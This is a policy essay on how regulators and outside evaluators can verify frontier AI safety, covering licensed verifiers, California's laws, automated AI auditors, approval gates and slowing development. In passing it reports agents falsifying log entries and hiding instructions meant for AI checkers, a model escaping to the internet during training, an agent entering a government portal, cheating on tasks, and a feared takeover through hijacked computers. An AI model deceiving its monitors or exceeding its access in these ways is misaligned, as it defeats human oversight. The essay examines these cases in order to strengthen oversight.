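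Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer learns the questions, because it could train its next model on them. The questions are harder to protect when evaluators work inside a company, especially on the company's devices. Embedded evaluators may therefore have to reserve some tests for use elsewhere.

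Regulators could receive the evidence that evaluators have to withhold from the public. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is more independent than OpenAI's managers but isn't a regulator. Bank examiners' findings do reach the regulator, because the examiners work for it.

### Companies that choose their assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who assesses them and on what terms. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The four organisations OpenAI chose have good reputations, and some have published uncomfortable findings about its models. But another developer could choose friendlier assessors, and the public might not notice.

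Companies can also refuse evaluators' requests. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. METR can say publicly when a company declines, but it can't force the company to agree, whereas a nuclear inspector can require an operator to open a locked door.

Voluntary arrangements can start sooner than legally required ones. METR was working inside Anthropic more than a year before Illinois will require its first audit, and its staff can already see things that the law doesn't entitle an auditor to see. A legislature could give a regulator the right to appoint evaluators and station them at a developer, with access that the developer couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable report.

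For now, outsiders can compel OpenAI to produce evidence only through regulators' formal requests and the courts. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the week of its announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's assessors agreed to examine particular models and questions, so they may never see records of most of those incidents. A court could order OpenAI to produce those records, but lawsuits of this size usually take years.

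## Adding capacity through licensed verifiers and automated testing

Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but there are few of them, and each company decides whom to invite. Governments could license private organisations to do additional checks, and evaluators could use AI for parts of their work. Licensing could also weaken developers' control over who assesses them, though California's first licensing law mostly leaves that control in place.

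### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system they called regulatory markets. It works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations work out how to check for those outcomes and apply to the government for a licence.
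3. Each developer has to hire one of the licensed organisations, which checks its systems and can penalise it.
4. The government audits the licensed organisations and withdraws the licence of any that fail to secure the outcomes.

Supporters expect licensed verifiers to move faster than an agency because they can change their tests while the required outcome stays the same. A verifier that develops a better test can use it immediately, whereas an agency may have to consult the public and rewrite a rule first. Private verifiers can also pay staff more than most governments can, and they have a commercial incentive to find cheaper and quicker methods.

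The fourth step is the hardest, because the government can't judge a verifier by outcomes without knowing whether the outcomes were achieved. If officials can't estimate how dangerous a developer's models are, they can't tell whether a verifier has estimated it correctly. The system reduces the amount of testing the government has to do, but the government still needs people who understand the tests.

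Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes a milder version. It calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. The policy analyst Keller Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's verifiers could not impose meaningful penalties on a client without losing that client's fees. A voluntary scheme also tends to attract developers that expect to pass, since one with something to hide can stay out and lose only the legal protection.

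Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs would keep the facts about AI separate from political decisions about what to do. Scholl replies that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. He is right that licensing verifiers can't stop politicians from disputing their findings, but a regulator would still be better off with a disputed finding than with none.

### California's two laws

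Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which was initially close to Fathom's own idea. The March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early draft required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

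The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and the tests they plan to use. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. A designated IVO may accept payment from a company it assesses, but only at market rates, and the amount can't depend on the result.

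An earlier draft of SB 813 would have put a seven-member commission in charge of the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in people who know the technology but also gives developers a say in the criteria for their own assessors.

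The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors' main duties are to sign their reports, avoid financial interests that could bias them, and not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but the final version apparently lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

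These laws try to build an auditing profession before requiring anyone to use it. California's legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier bills, including a draft of SB 53. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was that no framework existed for deciding who could do the audits and to what standard. Industry groups had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". Building the profession first is sensible, but it takes time. The ban on unregistered auditors begins almost 28 months after Newsom signed the law, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow more than 100-fold. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to carry out both laws sooner.

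### California's November recommendations

The same order convened four outside experts to advise on stronger rules. The resulting paper, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November 2026. Hadfield was one of the four experts, and the proposal for licensed verifiers resembles her own.

The recommendations would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider choosing the verifier for each developer.

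| | California law in November 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | voluntary | compulsory, from training to deployment |
| Who chooses the verifier | the developer | the state should consider doing so |
| What regulators see | no verifier's findings required | unredacted findings |
| Critical incidents | report within 15 days | report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
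| Emergencies | no power to halt a model | an immediate order to halt, which courts can review |
| AI that designs AI | no limit | power to cap it, and disclosure of the computing power developers devote to it |

Access to unredacted findings would be the most useful change for a regulator. Illinois' auditors may see everything they need, but the state can receive a redacted version of their findings. California's officials would be able to judge for themselves whether the redacted passages mattered.

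The shorter reporting deadline would help less than it appears to, because it doesn't make developers notice incidents sooner. OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. A verifier that continuously checked the right records might have discovered the entry earlier.

None of this is binding unless the legislature passes new laws. Its members can propose bills from 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers, but his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, did not mention verifiers.

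In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a similar proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, and large developers would have to engage one twice a year. If each check took two months, regulators' newest evidence would never be more than eight months old, compared with 14 months for a yearly check of the same length.

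### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main objection is that verifiers will compete for business by offering faster, more lenient reviews. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another. Agencies that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Despite having the kind of government recognition that IVOs would have, the agencies gave top grades to securities that did not deserve them.

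Accountants are a more mixed precedent. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron collapsed. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

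The comparison with credit ratings fits best where developers have a lot to gain from passing an audit. Banks needed AAA grades to sell their securities to many investors, so a lenient rating was very valuable. Under SB 813, an audit gives a developer little more than evidence to use in court, so developers have little reason to shop around for a lenient verifier, or to hire one at all. The bill's early drafts offered protection from lawsuits, which would have made a lenient verifier much more valuable. A law that required certification before release would increase that value further, and would need stronger safeguards against shopping around than California has now.

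Bad approvals by AI verifiers would also be harder to detect than bad credit ratings were. Investors could eventually check ratings against whether borrowers repaid their loans. If a verifier wrongly approves a developer's precautions against a rare catastrophe, the error may go unnoticed because the catastrophe may never occur.

### Making leniency unprofitable

A verifier gains from leniency if the fees it keeps exceed the penalty it expects. Let F be the yearly fees from a client that would leave a strict verifier, C the cost of losing the licence, and p the yearly chance that leniency leads to that loss. Leniency pays when:

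p × C < F

Suppose a verifier would lose $10 million by being strict and $100 million if it were caught being lenient. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so leniency pays. It stops paying when the chance rises above 10%. The threat of losing a licence therefore does little unless someone checks the verifier's work. A government could raise the chance above 10% by repeating a random sample of each verifier's tests, and a bad verifier might then lose its licence before anyone was hurt.

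Another remedy is to reduce F by making the verifier's income independent of the client's satisfaction. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, which its June 2026 policy proposals suggested alongside licensing. But Anthropic privately gave legislators a draft bill that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check them, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

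The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on how they are chosen and paid, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. It also relied on remeasuring chimney emissions, which is easier than checking a judgment about AI.

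Scholl thinks assigning verifiers at random would defeat the purpose of a market, because a verifier that gets clients by lottery has no reason to improve its methods. This is a good objection to a pure lottery, but officials could give more work to verifiers whose findings others can reproduce. Verifiers would then compete to impress the state by finding faults. The state would need experts who could recognise good work, and the arrangement would achieve little if only two or three organisations were qualified.

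Publishing methods and results would let other evaluators do some of that judging. SB 813 requires IVOs to send the state a yearly report summarising their standards and methods. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results too. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several groups access and full control over what they write. Verifiers would still have to keep individual test questions secret.

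People disagree about whether making audits compulsory would improve them. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that companies will do only the minimum the law requires, and that assessors will find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. He may be right about companies that already cooperate with evaluators. But even the minimum would be an improvement at a company that would otherwise allow no checks, provided the verifier has to test the models, not just confirm that the paperwork exists.

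### Work that governments may have to do themselves

Governments can combine public and private checks. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, for aircraft, radio equipment, company accounts, medical software and other products and services. It looked at who developed the test, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

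Public bodies tended to do more of the work when four conditions held:

- the harm could fall on outsiders and be severe
- the risk was poorly understood
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the evidence was sensitive

In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of officials. Public bodies also did more in industries with only a few large companies.

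Frontier AI meets all these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or other confidential details. They think private firms, under public supervision, could handle tests that use a model only as a customer would, as well as audits of a company's security and management. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for this work.

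The comparison shows what governments do, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness directly. Public involvement can also be weaker than it looks. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The argument about sensitive evidence is still convincing. A developer may hesitate to show a commercial verifier how it trains its models, because the verifier may work for a rival next month. It has less reason to fear a government institute with legal duties of secrecy.

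This division would leave public bodies with the tightest deadlines, because the tests that need the deepest access concern capabilities and tendencies that can change with every new model, while a company's management procedures change more slowly. California's recommendations would instead give much of the testing to licensed private bodies, with the state setting standards and receiving the findings. That would probably produce more tests sooner, but officials who had never run such tests would struggle to challenge the results.

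### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the American AI industry regulate itself through a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

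An industry body could move faster in some ways. It could charge its members enough to match the salaries they pay, hire people who had recently worked on frontier models, and change its testing rules without waiting for Congress. Having a single body would also remove members' temptation to shop around between verifiers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves its rules. AI has no comparable federal law or agency. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with these laws and SEC oversight.

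FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of them have much influence over it. A frontier AI body might have only five to ten members, each paying a large share of its budget, and any one of them could cripple it by leaving. It would need a law that made membership compulsory and an agency that could overrule it. With those, it could be a useful source of staff and money, but Congress would have to do much of the slow work that the proposal seems to avoid.

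### What AI can already test

There are too few assessors, no matter who employs them, so evaluators increasingly use AI to do parts of their work. Software has long been able to run and score tests with clear answers, such as whether an agent broke into a simulated network. More recently, evaluators have begun using AI to conduct conversations, write tests and read transcripts.

In July 2025 Anthropic described three agents it had built to audit other models. One tried to find the cause of a flaw that researchers had trained into a model and hidden. Another wrote tests for a behaviour that people had described to it. A third held many conversations with a model to look for anything odd. Later that year METR did something similar with transcripts, using GPT-5 to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

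| Task for the AI | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of a hidden flaw, in one investigation | 13% | 87% missed |
| The same, combining many investigations | 42% | 58% missed |
| Write a test that detects a described behaviour | 88% | 12% failed |
| Find odd behaviours that researchers had planted | 7 of 10 | 3 missed |
| Recognise known cases of cheating | 95% | 5% missed |
| Flag cheating in new transcripts | 14 of 27 alarms | 13 false alarms, unknown number missed |

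AI did well when people told it what to look for and much worse when it had to work out what was wrong. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams found the cause of the same hidden flaw. These results come from 2025 and newer models would probably do better, but the models METR tested in 2026 still failed to design useful evaluations.

In October 2025 Anthropic also released Petri, a free program in which one model plays the user and simulates the tools that the model under test uses, and another grades the conversation. Anthropic used it to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. A regulator with a small staff could run such a program every night, which would reduce the verification lag to about a day for the behaviours it covers.

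An AI that screens test sessions saves people a lot of time even if it makes mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 7% of the attempts it read for METR. At that rate, an AI that read the 141,006 test sessions Anthropic searched in July 2026 would leave about 9,900 for people to check. Six people each reading 50 a day would need 33 working days, compared with 470 to read every session, though about half of the sessions they read would be false alarms.

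### What still needs people

People still have to decide which dangers to test for and what result would be unacceptable. They have to negotiate access, interview staff, and judge whether an agent that exceeded its instructions was confused or deceptive. They also have to check the AI's analysis, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found, and make sure it covers all the records. Anthropic's agents missed the January 2026 break-in because they never searched the relevant sessions, so better judgment would not have helped them find it.

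These tasks limit how much automation can shorten a full check. Suppose a check takes eight weeks, and evaluators spend three of them running tests and reading transcripts. If AI did that part ten times faster, the check would still take more than five weeks. Automation helps most by making narrow checks quick enough to repeat constantly, while people concentrate on the parts that take longest.

### Shared blind spots

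A second AI checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 1%. But if the second checker also misses eight in ten of the actions the first one misses, the pair misses 8%.

Two 2025 papers suggest that an AI model used to check another may miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Using a rival company's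 model as the checker is still sensible, but it offers less protection than it seems to. These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so they can't establish how often two models would overlook the same dangerous act.

A tested model might also exploit the checker on purpose. An agent that expects an AI to read its transcript could hide instructions for that AI in the text, or falsify entries, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case.

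Evaluators can test a checker by planting faults and counting how many it finds. This only shows how well it catches the kinds of fault people have thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts the checker passed. METR had GPT-5 check attempts for cheating, and it passed 358 of them. If METR's staff had reread 100 of those at random and found no cheating, they still could not have ruled out with 95% confidence that the other 258 included nine cases. GPT-5 would then have caught only 14 of 23 cases. Reading more transcripts would reduce the uncertainty but use up the time the automated checker was supposed to save.

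## Making development wait for verification

The other way to close the mismatch is to slow or hold back changes in capability. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) between findings, where L is the verification lag and T is the time capability takes to double, so doubling T has the same effect as halving L. With a 15-month lag and a four-month doubling time, capability grows about 13-fold between findings. It grows 3.7-fold if auditors cut the lag to seven and a half months or developers slow down until capability doubles every eight months, and 1.9-fold if both happen.

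Halving the lag requires more evaluators, who are scarce. Doubling T doesn't, but developers have to accept growth of 2.8 times a year instead of eight. Slower growth also gives evaluators more time to replace saturated tests and legislators more time to revise thresholds, which the formula doesn't account for.

A regulator could require approval before each important change, agree in advance which changes need no approval, or slow development overall.

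### Approval gates

An approval gate delays a training run or release until someone accepts the evidence that it is safe enough. That evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested using them for decisions about both developing and deploying a model. Unlike a system card, which can simply list test results, a safety case has to explain why those results make the next step acceptable.

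In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

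The dissent report is a good idea because it makes finding faults somebody's job. A dissenter might have objected to the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and auditors get only enough access to check the argument. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

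According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it reaches customers. A review only before release would have left internal deployment, where several of the worst risks arise, unchecked.

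A gate makes the developer wait for a check instead of carrying on while the regulator's evidence goes out of date. Suppose a developer takes eight weeks to build each model and stops work during the check. A three-week check would lengthen the cycle to 11 weeks, and a four-month doubling time to five and a half months. A 13-week check, the length of METR's assessment of four companies, would lengthen the cycle to 21 weeks and the doubling time to ten and a half months. In practice the developer would start on the next model during the check, so the slowdown would be smaller. Developers would have a strong reason to give evaluators quick access, but also to press for easy approval, as banks once pressed the credit-rating agencies.

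On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed levels of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

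Perplexity is a poor trigger on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Laws based on training compute don't capture those gains either. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

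### Approved ranges of change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to AI medical software before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, a mechanism Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

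Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. The manufacturer's plan for updating it might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer could then update the program every two months, even if the FDA took a year to review the plan, because that review would cover all the versions the plan allows.

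A general-purpose model is much harder to confine to a range. The stroke program has one use and a few possible outputs, so one set of scans is enough to test most of what matters. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code might also change its knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to deceive people.

A minimum score protects patients because medical software is dangerous mainly when it gets worse. A frontier model can also become dangerous by getting better, so its plan would need a maximum score too. Evaluators would then have to show that the model can't do something, which is hard to do with tests.

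Regulators could still use approved ranges for features that are easier to limit than capability. A plan might let a developer change a model's prompts and interface freely but require a new review before agents get internet access or more than a set amount of computing power per task. This would suit updates to a model that customers already use but would do little for new models. If a plan let capability double before the next review, a developer whose models double in capability every four months would reach the limit in four months.

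### A slower overall pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

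Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not want to halt training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

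The essay linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request did not call for an immediate slowdown.

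In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit, the most specific of these, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. METR took almost exactly 90 days to produce its four-company report, so outsiders could finish a serious assessment within the longer wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. That is long enough only for the sort of test that evaluators already do before a release.

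The wait would also slow progress itself, though it is hard to know by how much. Suppose each model takes four months to build, is twice as capable as the last, and is essential for building the next. A 14-day wait would reduce growth over 15 months from 13-fold to about 10-fold, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about 4.5-fold. These are upper limits on the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

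AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has more drastic suggestions, which it calls tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would divide each company's computing power:

- at least 70% for serving outside customers
- at least 25% for safety research, with the code and results published
- the remaining 5% for anything else, including making models more capable

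Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. Requiring companies to publish what they do with the 25% solves this problem. A company would pay the whole cost of any capability research but share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to do any. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

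AI Futures Project also proposes barring companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Developers would then often release a model to the public before using it for research, so evaluators would have evidence from public use first. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 and automated research partly because public use of the model had produced no sign of danger.

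In the long term, AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by licensed or approved assessors. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group accepts such a high figure because it thinks going at full speed would be worse. A larger problem is that nobody can yet measure this kind of risk well enough to tell 1% from 3%. Auditors can measure shares of computing power, although these are a crude substitute for risk.

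### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work during 2026 without any law that made them do so.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks | the Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra could reach a critical level of hacking ability | training resumed |
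| OpenAI, August | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | the same | the run restarted |
| OpenAI, September | training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | a model in training reached the internet | training and testing resumed |
| Anthropic, November | initial training of its next model | at least six weeks, until January | a higher standard of safety, with no specific incident | still on hold in early December |

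OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the two weeks in August to harden its research environments, attack them itself and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Anthropic also halted outside hacking tests that month and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

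The August work did not prevent the next failure. On 20 September a research model used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access during training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI later built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The August work and the new control are improvements, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and the September incident shows that a company can end a pause in good faith while its safeguards are still faulty.

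An earlier case was more like an ordinary safety test. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding monitoring.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day he announced the delay. The company also held back internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

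One-off pauses this short hardly change the verification problem. Even if all progress had stopped for 11 days, growth over a 15-month lag would have fallen only from 13.5-fold to 12.6-fold. A six-week stop would have reduced it to about 10.6-fold. To match the effect of doubling T, developers would have to stop for half of the 15 months. These pauses are more useful for repairing a known fault than for letting outsiders catch up.

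They are also optional. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. To its credit, Anthropic has since delayed training anyway, but another company could decide otherwise. Amodei now says that voluntary action isn't enough and that the rules have to bind every frontier developer.

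### Objections to slowing down

A developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A law could solve this problem within the United States. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a voluntary solution in *Coordinated pausing*, in which developers would pause together when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Their plan relies on companies trusting one another to stop.

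American law can't make Chinese companies wait. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that rules which slow Western developers without equally slowing others amount to "strategic abdication". AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot by copying American models and methods. If so, the United States could delay development for a while and keep its lead, but not indefinitely. Slower development would also leave more time to protect models from theft, which could erase the lead.

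Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These restrictions would make a domestic slowdown safer for the United States but could make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

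Slowing down also delays benefits. Koonin lists better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and expects that people who want these benefits will gradually weaken any government's restraint. Amodei also takes the delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much people lose depends on what is delayed. If a developer holds back only its next model, people can keep using existing ones, which the 70% rule might even make cheaper to use, but they would have to wait longer for better ones.

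Asianet Newsable reports that critics also worry tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. Requiring safety cases would favor large companies, which can more easily afford to write them. A minimum share for outside customers would be even worse for newcomers, because a start-up with no customers couldn't meet a 70% minimum. Legislators would need to exempt new companies and then stop large ones from using the exemption.

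The most immediate obstacle is political. President Trump has rejected a slowdown and warned that China could catch up. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have shown more interest in regulation but may find the White House unreceptive. States might act sooner, for example if California adopts its advisers' proposal for a power to halt a model.

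Some politicians think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

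### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

A slowdown helps regulators only if it happens, so they would have to verify that too. Koonin argues that this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Enrichment plants are large, and inspectors can visit them and count the material inside. The chips and data centres that train a dangerous model also serve advertising and science, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He says outsiders could not tell a 70-billion-parameter model training on rented computers from a weather forecast. (Parameters are roughly the same as weights.)

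Koonin is right about a model of that size, but such a model is well below the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Trained on 15 trillion tokens, his model would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, and only a few known companies can afford them. Hidden training by a foreign state is a more serious problem, and so is the possibility that small models will become dangerous.

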